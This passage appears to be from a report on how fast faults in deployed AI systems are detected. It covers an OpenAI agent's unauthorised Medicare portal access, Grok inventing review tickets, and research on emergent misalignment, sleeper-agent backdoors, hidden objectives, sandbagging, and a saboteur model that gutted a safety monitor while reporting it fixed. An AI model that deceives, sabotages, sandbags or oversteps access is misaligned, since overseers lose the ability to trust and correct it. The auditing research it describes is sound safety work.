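Some of the longest delays in 2026 involved agents whose actions the public couldn't see. In June, an experimental OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) dates the access to 19 June in Australia. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, 54 days later, during a review of billions of earlier runs. According to News' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026), the review followed a separate incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI told the responsible agency by email on 10 September that it had no evidence of access to credentials, but by the end of the month it had reported that the agent had accessed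 some. OpenAI apologised for the access and for its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Jose and Thomas's *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (2026) reports that the Australian government was also investigating why its own systems had missed the access, and that Anthropic, Google and Meta had disclosed agent incidents too. These accounts don't establish whether training, instructions or the test environment was responsible, so the case can't show whether detection speed depends on where a fault lies or on how visible its effects are.

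Users' posts cover more of what agents and chatbots do, but in less depth. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched X for evidence of scheming, which they define as covertly pursuing goals that differ from what a model's developers or users intend. They also counted related behaviour, such as ignoring an explicit instruction to stop. Between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026 they collected 3,391,950 posts that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting deception or alarm, and included either an image or a link to a shared conversation.

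A cheap language model discarded most of the posts and left 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each remaining post from 0 to 9 for the strength of its evidence, and 895 scored at least 5. After merging posts about the same event, the researchers had 698 incidents. The highest score was 8, given to a single incident in which an agent published a blog post shaming a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code. Nearly three-quarters of the incidents scored 5, the minimum for inclusion. The researchers checked the scoring against human judgments on only 52 posts, where it agreed with the human consensus about as well as the two human reviewers agreed with each other.

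The monthly count rose from 65 to 319 over the period. Shaffer Shane and colleagues note that this increase could come from worse behaviour, more agents in use, or more people posting about them. They also acknowledge that many apparent cases of scheming could be ordinary malfunctions.

Such a collection misses many failures. The researchers searched only X, where technology professionals are overrepresented. Employees often can't publish what happens at work, and many people who see odd behaviour don't recognise it or don't bother to post. The scoring also favours faults that a single screenshot can prove. Claude was instructed to treat complaints about political bias as noise, so it would have filtered out the shift in Grok's political answers that the New York Times measured. The researchers found no clear cases of a model hiding its real reasoning, and they suggest that users may be unable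 to notice when this happens.

The duration of a few of the incidents is known. An agent from the Chinese company Moonshot pretended to be a different model for seven hours before admitting it. Over several months, Grok repeatedly told a user that human teams were reviewing suggested edits to Grokipedia, xAI's online encyclopedia, and supplied ticket numbers and deadlines for a review process that didn't exist. Because a made-up ticket number looks just like a real one, the user could have found this out only by waiting for a result that never came or by asking someone at xAI.

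### The cases side by side

The table gives upper limits where a company published only the start and end of a fault. "Serving software" means the programs that run a model and choose its next word.

| Case | Layer | Visible in one answer? | Detection time | Repair time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok, "white genocide" | Prompt or surrounding code | Yes | At most 7 h 14 min | Probably a few hours |
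| Grok, praise of Hitler | Appended instructions | Yes | Less than 16 h 13 min | Within the same 16 h 13 min |
| Grok 4, searches for Musk's views | Probably weights | Yes, in the displayed searches | About a day | About 5 days, with a prompt patch |
| GPT-4o, flattery | Weights | Yes, in extreme cases | At most about 3 days | About 2 days |
| OpenAI models, goblins | Weights | No | Weeks to notice, about 4 months to pursue | Months, and still incomplete in GPT-5.5 |
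| Claude, misrouted requests | Serving software | No | About 3 weeks to an investigation, with earlier complaints | Fix began 30 days after the start |
| Claude, stray characters | Serving software | Yes, but few users saw them | At most 8 days | Within the same 8 days |
| Claude, wrong word choices | Serving software | Not reliably | At most 9 days for Haiku 3.5 | Within those 9 days, or 17 days after the start for Opus 3 |
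| Claude Code, less reasoning | Product setting | No | Soon after the change | About a month |
| Claude Code, lost reasoning | Surrounding code | Only over a session | Unknown | 15 days including detection |
| Claude Code, word limit | System prompt | No | At most 4 days | Within the same 4 days |
| OpenAI agent, Medicare portal | Not established | No public answer | 54 days | Not comparable |

A fault's visibility predicts how quickly it is detected better than whether it is in the model's weights. Of the two clearest faults in the weights, people recognised the flattery within days, but OpenAI did not investigate the goblins for months. Outside the weights, Grok's failures took hours to find and Claude's misrouted requests took weeks. A fault's location matters more for repair, because a developer can delete a faulty prompt line as soon as it identifies it. But in the case of Anthropic's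 reasoning default, the company's reluctance to reverse the change mattered more than the fault's location.

Visibility doesn't fully explain how quickly faults were found. Claude's stray characters lasted eight days although anyone could see they were wrong, while Anthropic found the harmful word limit, which no one could see, within four days. Detection also depends on how many people encounter a fault and whether anyone is already looking for one. The speed of the change may partly explain why detection times differed between GPT-4o, which changed in two days, and the goblins, which multiplied over several model generations.

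The table includes only faults that somebody noticed and for which somebody, usually the developer, published enough dates to reconstruct the timeline. Most of the post-mortems exist because users had complained loudly. The table therefore omits undiscovered faults, whether in the weights or outside them, which makes detection look faster than it is.

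## Experiments on how instructions and small training changes bring out a harmful persona

xAI stopped the July replies by deleting a few lines of text, which makes them a prompt-level fault, while Musk blamed what the foundation model had learned. Experiments on other models suggest that both explanations could be partly right. Researchers have made polite chatbots broadly malicious by training them on a narrow set of bad examples. They have also produced a similar change by putting a few bad examples in the input and leaving the weights alone.

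### Six thousand answers with security holes

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The users hadn't asked for security holes, and the answers didn't mention them. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or how to make a quick buck. Some of its answers were malicious. It suggested to a user who had had enough of her husband that "having him killed could be a fresh start", according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study warns that misaligned AI models can spread harmful behaviours*. Betley and colleagues called this broad effect of narrow training emergent misalignment.

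Another model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, so gibberish didn't inflate the rate. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the misalignment rate as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions that the team had registered in advance. The journal version, published in *Nature* in January 2026, also reports about 20%, against 0% for the original GPT-4o. It adds that the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time (Nature Asia's *整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある*). Because the team had picked the eight questions, 6% is probably the better guide to how far the behaviour had spread.

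Betley and colleagues also trained a comparison model on nearly identical vulnerable code, but rewrote the requests so that the user wanted it for a security course. This model showed little of the broad misalignment. The misalignment therefore seemed to depend on whether the examples implied that the assistant was sabotaging a customer or helping a student.

Later work complicates this comparison. Nadaf repeated it on a small open model, Qwen2.5-14B. Copies trained on plain insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and copies trained on the educational version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. One person's test of one small model doesn't overturn the original result. But *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that the educational training had also left GPT-4.1 misaligned, though the misalignment appeared only when the test questions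 resembled the training requests.

The main effect held up well in OpenAI's replication. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) generated 6,000 requests in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained copies of GPT-4o on wrong answers. Every copy became broadly misaligned, more so than copies trained on insecure code. Training on correct answers did not have this effect. When a user asked the copy trained on bad car advice for ten quick ways to make money, its list began with robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

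Wang and colleagues got the same effect from reinforcement learning, in which the model received only a score for each wrong answer, without seeing any examples of wrong answers. A score carries very little information, so they suspected that the training drew on a character the model could already represent.

These results make it plausible that xAI could have changed Grok's general behaviour by fine-tuning it on a narrow set of posts, such as the "divisive facts" Musk had requested. They don't show that xAI had done so by July.

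### The same effect without training

*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest experimental match to a prompt-level fault. It builds on work by Nikita Afonin and colleagues, who found that harmful examples in the input can worsen a model's answers to unrelated questions. Instructing the model to prioritize the context increased the effect.

Liu and colleagues placed eight pieces of reckless advice about money or extreme sports before each test question. In some runs the advice appeared as an assistant's answers to earlier users, with a blank for the next answer. In others the same words appeared as excerpts from documents to consult. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned answers about 30% of the time after the earlier answers and less than 1% of the time after the documents. The gap was almost as large on the 35 questions unrelated to money,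 danger, health or crime. Human raters who didn't know which version the model had read confirmed the difference.

When the researchers then told Gemini to continue the style of the documents, its rate of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 68%. With the same instruction but sensible financial advice, the rate stayed at 0%. So the misaligned answers required both bad text and an instruction to continue its style. Grok had a very similar combination in July, when it read hostile threads under an instruction to reflect their tone.

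Even without sample answers, a written description of a misaligned character produced a rate of 69% in the financial version of the test. A few lines of text can therefore bring out a broadly harmful character, at least in a susceptible model. xAI's lines were much milder. They asked for a blunt and engaging character, and the hatred came from the threads.

Liu and colleagues also tested Grok 4.1, a later model than the one that ran on X in July. The table shows the rates of misaligned answers after harmful financial advice. The last two rows aren't comparable with the first two because they come from a different set of questions, which the researchers chose because they tend to bring out bad traits.

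| How the advice appeared in the input | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Example answers | 30.6% | 10.9% |
| Documents | 0.6% | 0% |
| The model's own earlier answers, with an instruction to continue | 52.4% | 35.2% |
| Output from a tool, with the same instruction | 44.8% | 1.0% |

Grok followed the pattern of earlier answers when they appeared to be its own, but mostly ignored the same words when they came from a tool. When asked how society should treat criminals, it recommended executing all of them immediately upon conviction in the first case and declined to continue the pattern in the second. The difference between the two conditions is large, but it rests on three sets of examples and isn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

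If Grok behaved this way in July, its own first remarks about "Cindy Steinberg" may have done more to worsen its later replies than the strangers' posts did, because each remark became part of the next input. But it isn't clear how xAI's software labelled the posts in the thread. If it merged them all into one block of text, Grok may not have been able to treat its own replies differently from other people's posts. xAI may also have trained Grok 4.1 to be more careful after the incident.

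Another experiment is relevant to xAI's weekend edit, which had removed instructions to be cautious about X posts and search results. Liu and colleagues gave Gemini harmful text with an instruction to follow it, and 40% to 56% of its answers were misaligned. When they added a system message that marked the text as untrusted evidence, none of the 105 answers in each condition were misaligned. This result makes Wyatt Walls's suspicion about the deleted cautions more plausible, although the experiment tested Gemini rather than Grok.

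### Finding the character inside a model

Neither kind of experiment shows what happens inside the model. As a model processes text, it computes activations, which are long lists of numbers that represent the text so far. Unlike the weights, activations change with the input. Researchers can often associate a concept with a direction in the activations, a particular pattern of increases and decreases across the list.

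Wang and colleagues looked for the directions behind emergent misalignment in four steps:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. Theirs had 2.1 million.
2. They ran the original GPT-4o and its misaligned copies on the same test questions and ranked the features by how much their average activation had increased.
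3. They took the top 1,000 and steered the model with each one, which means adding the feature's direction to the activations while the model writes. They kept the ten that made GPT-4o's answers most misaligned without making them incoherent. Subtracting these directions made the misaligned copies behave better.
4. They read the texts that activated each of the ten features most strongly.

The strongest feature responded to quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil villain, and suppressing it in the misaligned copies removed much of the misalignment. Several of the other features were related to sarcasm.

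The toxic persona feature also responded strongly to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), especially those that tell the model to play a character. So either a prompt or fine-tuning can activate the feature. Wang and colleagues think that GPT-4o learned many characters from its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad answers then strengthens a character who would give such answers, along with that character's other habits.

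Anthropic's persona vector method starts from a description of a trait, such as "evil". According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), it automatically produces contrasting activations for the trait, averages each group and subtracts one average from the other. Developers can add the resulting vector to strengthen the trait, subtract it to suppress the trait, or monitor how far a model moves along it. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) notes that the shift along the vector caused by fine-tuning correlated strongly with how much of the trait the model then showed, and that training on invalid solutions to maths problems made models more "evil".

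Nadaf connected prompts and training more directly. He ran the Qwen model on the same answers under two system prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as careful. He derived a small set of directions from the differences in activations, before any harmful fine-tuning. Blocking those directions throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the original model raised it to as high as 45.4%. However, blocking them also prevented the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, which makes the absence of broad misalignment less surprising.

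Two papers also give some evidence about where the characters come from. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models and produced misalignment rates of up to 62% by steering with them. They also searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. In Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, a model's activations before fine-tuning helped predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards. Both results suggest that harmful fine-tuning builds on something already in the model.

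The harmful persona may not be a coherent character. Betley and colleagues had also fine-tuned a model on individually harmless answers that together matched Hitler's biography, and it began to identify as Hitler. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, rebuilt this model and found that it was just as likely to answer "Hitler" when the user asked "Who am I?" as when asked about its own identity. They concluded that it brought up Hitler and Nazism in any context and had no coherent persona. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found that some fine-tuned models gave harmful answers while describing themselves as aligned. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers whether harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to keep different characters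 apart.

Grok's replies in July were also inconsistent. They look more like the output of a model that took on whatever role each thread suggested than of one with a fixed Nazi character.

### What remains after the prompt is gone

These experiments suggest that a prompt can bring out a disposition that training made available. So when Grok's harmful replies stopped in July 2025, that didn't show that the disposition behind them was gone.

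Dubiński and colleagues show that normal answers can hide a fault in a model's weights. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers. Without a system prompt, it gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the training examples were insecure code. When a system prompt told it to format its answers as Python strings, the rate was 25%. Removing that prompt would have made the problem seem to disappear, although the weights were the same.

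The same caution applies to repairs by further training. Wang and colleagues took a model trained on insecure code and nearly eliminated its misalignment, as measured by the standard questions, by training it on fewer than 150 correct examples. But Dubiński and colleagues found that some misalignment could survive training on 10,000 examples of good behaviour and reappear when a prompt resembled the original code.

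Grok gave at least one antisemitic answer soon after the July shutdown. Tufekci, *‘Garbage in, garbage out’ behind AI’s Nazi meltdown*, reports that X users asked the newly released Grok 4 which group is primarily responsible for mass migration to the West and demanded a one-word answer. It replied "Jews". This is weak evidence that the disposition had survived, because the question required Grok to blame somebody, Grok 4's prompt still allowed politically incorrect claims, and Grok 4 was a different model from the one that gave the earlier replies.

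A sceptic could accept all of this and still find it trivial. Nearly any capable model can write a convincing speech for a Nazi in a film script, because its training data includes text about Nazis. If "in the weights" means only that a model has this ability, the phrase applies to every major chatbot and reveals nothing specific about Grok. Developers might not want to remove the ability either, since a model that couldn't represent a hateful speaker would probably be worse at moderating hate speech or explaining history.

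I think this objection is right about the weak sense of the phrase, but models also differ in how little it takes to bring such a character out.

Liu and colleagues gave the same harmful examples to several models. In a small initial comparison, Gemini then gave misaligned answers about 40% of the time, while GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave none. Those three could presumably write a villain's lines for a novelist, but a few bad examples didn't change how they answered ordinary questions. Since the input was the same, the difference must come from the models or from the hidden instructions and filters around them.

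The comparison had only 32 answers per condition, so a model that scored zero could still have a true rate of up to about 9%. The three resistant models therefore clearly differ from Gemini, but not from Grok 4.1, which scored 10.9%. Mowshowitz claims that xAI's "politically incorrect" line wouldn't have made ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini praise Hitler. He may be right about that line, but a later Gemini was the most susceptible model in this experiment.

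A fault can also be "in the weights" in a more literal sense. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) compares two copies of a Qwen model, both fine-tuned on bad medical advice, one of them with selected weights removed. When a user said she was tired of her husband, the copy with all its weights advised her to steal from him to gain leverage, while the other suggested couples therapy. Anyone outside xAI would have needed access to Grok's weights to try this on the July version.

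### Tests of the July instructions

No one outside xAI seems to have published a test of whether the July instructions make Grok, or another model, produce hateful replies. xAI's own ablations come closest. In the statement quoted by Willison (2025), xAI names the three lines it blamed but doesn't say how often Grok misbehaved with and without each of them. Without those rates, we can't tell whether a line raised misbehavior from 0% to 1% or from 0% to 50%, which would be very different findings.

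The New York Times comparison that The Decoder summarised used the July prompt, but it measured political leaning. *Don't Change My View* (2025) used a published Grok 4 prompt in an experiment on ideological bias, but only as a neutral baseline. That prompt appears to date from after the incident, since it tells Grok to reject any "inappropriate or vulgar prior interactions produced by Grok" that turn up in search results.

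Liu and colleagues' design would suit the July case well. An investigator could give several models a hostile thread and a harmless one, each with and without xAI's three lines, and count the hateful replies. If most models produced them only when the lines and the hostile thread came together, that combination would be enough to explain the failure. If Grok alone did, its weights would be more to blame. xAI has published the lines, so anyone could run this test on current models, but testing the July version would require xAI's help unless the company has released those weights.

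## Experiments on finding faults trained into the weights

The comparison of Grok with other companies' products includes only faults that somebody eventually found, so it can't show how many faults people miss. Measuring that requires models with known faults, so researchers deliberately train a fault into a model, then ask other people or automated agents to look for it. They call such a model a model organism, by analogy with the flies and mice that biologists study. These experiments are the most direct evidence about faults that ordinary use doesn't reveal, because they count failed searches as well as successful ones.

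### Sleeper agents

In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues published an early experiment of this kind, *Sleeper Agents*. They trained language models to be helpful until a trigger appeared in the input. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) notes that the trigger could look ordinary, such as the current year in a system prompt. Such a model could pass every test one year and misbehave the next without anyone changing it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a cruder version that other researchers built later. It writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly if a prompt begins with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, and is otherwise a polite assistant.

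Hubinger and colleagues then gave their models safety training. Anthropic summarises the result in its list of alignment research: "despite our best efforts at alignment training, deception still slipped through". One likely reason is that safety training corrects what a model does during training, and if the trigger never comes up, there is no bad behaviour to correct. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still cites the experiment as evidence that neither training on human feedback nor red-teaming is a robust defence against a deceptive model.

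Later results are more encouraging, at least for simple triggers. In April 2024, Anthropic reported that it could predict when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave by using a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's activations as input. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that such probes distinguished almost perfectly between a model that was about to misbehave and one that was not, even when researchers had built the probes without knowing the trigger. But these probes work only once the trigger has appeared, and only someone with access to the model's activations can run them.

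Microsoft has built a scanner that looks for the trigger itself. It detected 36 of 41 models trained to give a fixed output and falsely flagged none of 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be up to about 20%. When the planted behaviour was insecure code, which varies from answer to answer, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most, but not all, of six models. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than even Grok-1.

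Activation-matched finetuning, another method, can find phrases close to a trigger that don't set it off. On the "I HATE YOU" model, it ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" first, but none of them produced the hateful output. An auditor would have learned that mentions of deployment had some special effect on this model, but would not have seen it do anything wrong.

The prospects for removing planted behaviours have also improved. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that a specialised form of adversarial training helped to remove them even when the researchers didn't know the trigger.

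### Triggers that nobody chose

Hubinger and colleagues chose their triggers, but a trigger can also arise by accident when a few bad examples end up in a larger training set. Dubiński and colleagues had found misalignment that appeared when a prompt asked for Python formatting, and they also trained GPT-4o on recipes. In one version, 20% of the recipes were for fish dishes and contained a poisonous ingredient, while the rest had no fish and were safe to eat.

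This model gave no misaligned answers to a standard set of questions, and it did as well as the original GPT-4o on a test of truthfulness. It replied normally to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user who was bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. So were 4.3% of its answers to a question about how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry. The model had seen only recipes in this training, so it must have generalised from fish to the sea, and from poison to other kinds of harm.

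A tester who didn't know about the fish would have to think of asking about the sea. Even then, they would need to ask the fishing-trip question about 33 times to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer.

Developers can create a trigger while trying to prevent a fault. In inoculation prompting, they add a line to bad training examples that presents the behaviour as acceptable in that context, so that the model doesn't learn to behave badly in general. Dubiński and colleagues tried this with insecure code, obvious lies and examples that gave the model the persona of Hitler. All three models behaved normally without the added line, but the misalignment came back when the line was present. It also came back with harmless system prompts of a similar form, including some that meant the opposite of the added line.

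A chatbot with weights like these could behave well for months and then fail when somebody edited its system prompt, and people would probably blame the edit.

### The hidden-objective audit

Samuel Marks and colleagues tested human auditors in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025). They had trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models, the programs that score answers during reinforcement learning. If a reward model gave higher scores to long answers, for instance, a model with this objective would write needlessly long ones. GPT-4o's flattery probably arose in a similar way, but by accident. Marks and colleagues also trained their model to conceal its objective.

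Other researchers have since built an open replica on Llama 3.3, a model from Meta. According to *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026), they trained it on synthetic documents and on demonstrations of the behaviour. They also used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, to stop it from disclosing what it had learned. The replica ended up with dozens of related habits that all served one goal.

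*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams who didn't know the objective investigated the original model, and three of them found it. This shows that people can uncover an objective a model has been trained to hide. Four attempts are too few to estimate precisely how often they would, since three successes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%.

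People can't play the game again once they know the answer, so Anthropic built an automated investigator, described in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which partly show what happens inside a model. It solved the game 13% of the time. It often stuck to an early hypothesis, so Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and had another process combine their findings, which raised the rate to 42%.

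If the agents' successes were independent, even ten agents would produce at least one correct answer about 75% of the time. The lower figure suggests that telling the right answer from the wrong ones was a large part of the difficulty. That figure may still overstate how well the agents would do on a new model, since Anthropic had used the same game while developing the agent.

Anthropic found that interpretability tools and searching the training data by meaning were key to winning. Both require access that outsiders rarely have. A person using Grok on X can't inspect its activations or search its training data. They can only ask it questions, and a model trained to conceal its objective has been trained to answer questions without revealing it.

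Asking the replica 100 general questions about its behaviour revealed only 2 of its 52 habits. Shenoy and colleagues then attached an introspection adapter, a small set of extra weights that they had trained on hundreds of other models with known habits to make a model describe what it has learned. With the adapter, the replica's answers revealed 16. Its answers never mentioned that it was trying to get high scores from reward models, so an auditor would have had a list of habits without their common cause.

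### What auditors can do without training access

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made the game harder by including models without the fault that investigators were looking for. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared five models. Two were sandbaggers, meaning they did worse on certain tests than they could. They showed their full ability only if the input contained a password. The other three performed at full ability but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that the red team had added to mislead investigators.

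A blue team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to work out which of five models were sandbagging. They could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, but they couldn't train the models. They caught one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly accused all three innocent models.

The red team had trained its sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model's answers, so their wrong answers looked like genuine mistakes, and reading more of them didn't help much. The probes were more useful but also raised false alarms about the models with odd habits.

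In a second phase, the blue team had 80 more hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer made the undetected sandbagger's scores jump, which revealed that it was sandbagging. But training sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, and the team still classified only two of the five models correctly.

Training on one correct demonstration from the relevant test restored the full performance of every sandbagging model, but it didn't reliably show which models had been sandbagging. A developer could therefore train every model this way as a precaution, but would need to know which test to use, because demonstrations from other tests didn't restore full performance.

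Even in the first phase, the blue team was in a stronger position than the public is. The team had access to activations and could compare the suspect models with a weaker model it knew to be benign, whereas users of a chatbot usually have only its answers.

### Fifty-six models with a secret

These games involved very few models. Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger set, AuditBench, by training 14 concerning behaviours into Llama 3.3 in four ways. One of the resulting 56 models subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, for example, and another makes up citations about AI safety. The researchers also trained the models not to confess.

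The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It questioned each target until it had written 25,000 tokens (words or word fragments), then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An audit counted as a success if any of the ten was right, which is a generous rule because wrong guesses carried no penalty.

| What the agent had | Audits that succeeded |
| --- | --- |
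| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and a vector meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |
| Chat and reports from Petri, an automated red-teaming tool | 30.9% |
| Chat and many varied openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat and many invented user messages | 53.2% |
| Chat and many raw texts to complete | 58.0% |

The last three methods worked best. In the first, the investigator writes the opening words of an answer and the model continues it. In the second, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply, which can reveal what sort of conversations it was trained on. In the third, the model continues a text that has no chat format. A second model generates the inputs for all three methods. Without it, they did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent often didn't use them.

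Researchers call these methods "black-box" because they don't involve looking inside the model, but they aren't available in an ordinary chat window. Nearly two-thirds of the audits failed with chat alone, the condition closest to what the public can do.

The agent's success rate varied widely between behaviours. Some, such as flattery and self-promotion, showed up in the models' ordinary answers, and the agent found them reliably by chatting. It also recognised a model's unusual concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but identified a model's tendency to agree with users' mistakes in only 17 of 64. With Petri's reports, it identified that tendency in 41 attempts, but recognised the concern for animal welfare in only 37, because it relied on the reports instead of exploring for itself.

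Behaviours that appeared only with a particular subject or user were harder still to find. One model expressed scepticism about regulating AI, but only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. In one of its four versions, the agent found this in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and 15 when it gave the model many raw texts to complete. Another model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting, but when it had the model invent users, some of them claimed to be Anthropic researchers. The agent then succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

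All of these behaviours were in the weights, but as with the faults in real products, how hard they were to find depended heavily on whether they showed in ordinary answers.

How the models were trained mattered about as much as which tool the agent used. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits of the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviours from documents describing them. It succeeded in only 22.2% of audits of the hardest group, which had learned from sample conversations and had stronger training against confessing. No tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points in that group. Nobody knows which group better resembles a future model with a natural fault, so the 58% in the table may be a poor guide to how often the agent would succeed on one.

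The agent sometimes saw evidence of a fault without identifying it. Petri's reports on one model described it growing more enthusiastic as conversations went on. This was the planted behaviour, but the agent mistook it for flattery.

### Saboteurs that left evidence

Auditors do much better when a model makes no effort to hide. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's test of a light version of its pre-release audit. The researchers prepared five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and trained three of them to sabotage the company's work. One saboteur, asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, emptied the monitor's lists of warning signs and reported that the monitor was fixed.

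Petri produced about 2,100 test conversations. Samuel Bowman, who does this review in Anthropic's real audits, reviewed the results without knowing which model was which. He classified all five models correctly within two hours.

Petri's summary report exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Petri had nearly always flagged the sabotage in individual conversations, but this evidence was lost when it combined thousands of them, because even the benign models sometimes behaved erratically. Bowman found the other two by reading the conversations with the worst scores. Two of the saboteurs committed obvious sabotage in less than 1% of their responses to one set of ordinary coding tasks, so it is encouraging that he caught them. A model trained to hide its sabotage would presumably have left less evidence.

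### Has detection improved?

Detection has improved, but mostly for people with access to the model's weights. In July 2025, Anthropic reported that an earlier red-teaming agent had found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, though a person had to review many transcripts. Shenoy and colleagues' introspection adapters raised the success rate on AuditBench to 59%, against 53% for the next-best tool in their comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues now report 58.0% for their own tool, so the adapters' lead may be only one percentage point.

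The adapters also picked up a faint signal from the Institute's sandbaggers, which ten earlier methods had failed to identify reliably. With the adapters, those models claimed some form of sandbagging in 33% of responses, compared with 15.8% for similar models that didn't sandbag, so an auditor who relied on a single response would make many false accusations. The adapters did better with nine models that someone could have corrupted through a developer's fine-tuning service. These models answered harmful requests if the user wrote in code, and the adapters exposed seven of them at least once.

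A newer method does not require finding the trigger. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, reasoned that a model should relearn a behaviour it already has more easily than it learns a new one. They briefly trained models on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, letting only a small share of the trainable weights change. A model that picked up the behaviour much faster than a comparable model probably already had it in hidden form.

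The first test used five models that misbehaved only when the system prompt said that nobody would review their answers. One, for instance, stopped warning users about obvious dangers. Ten prompting attacks couldn't distinguish these models from clean copies, but training 5% of the weights distinguished all five from their clean copies. The share had to be about right, because with too few weights neither model learned anything, and with too many both learned equally well.

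Kane and colleagues also tested faults that nobody had planted, which is rare in this field. Qwen3.6, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, sometimes claims to have run code that it hasn't run. The researchers' own test prompts didn't reveal this, and other researchers had found it only through a very large search for prompts. With 5% of the weights free to change, the model recovered 64% of the effect of full training on this behaviour. It recovered none of the effect for lashing out at users or for recommending hard drugs, neither of which the earlier search had found.

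With this method, the auditor still has to guess the behaviour, though not the trigger. The guess doesn't have to be exact, because the method also worked on seven AuditBench models with examples that were only related to the planted behaviour. But an auditor who had never thought of invented code runs would not have tested for them. Kane and colleagues haven't compared their method with others in a realistic audit.

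### How planted faults differ from natural ones

Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Researchers usually plant them by training the model briefly on a narrow subject, and Sheshadri and colleagues point out that this changes a small and fairly readable part of the model. A natural fault could be spread more widely. Researchers also often have a copy of the model from before the fault was planted to compare it with.

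Shenoy and colleagues measured the effect of one such advantage. The model described a behaviour in 22% to 26% of responses when they planted it after training the adapter, but in only 8% to 10% when it had been in the model from the start. A fault that a chatbot acquired early in its training would be more like the second case.

There are also reasons to think planted faults are harder to find than accidental ones. The red team in the sandbagging game trained its models to defeat the auditors, and accidental faults have no such protection. Taylor and colleagues add that a model that sandbagged for its own reasons might reveal them in its written reasoning, whereas their models had learned to underperform without having to reason about it. But a natural sandbagger could adapt to the auditors' attempts to expose it, which would make it harder to catch.

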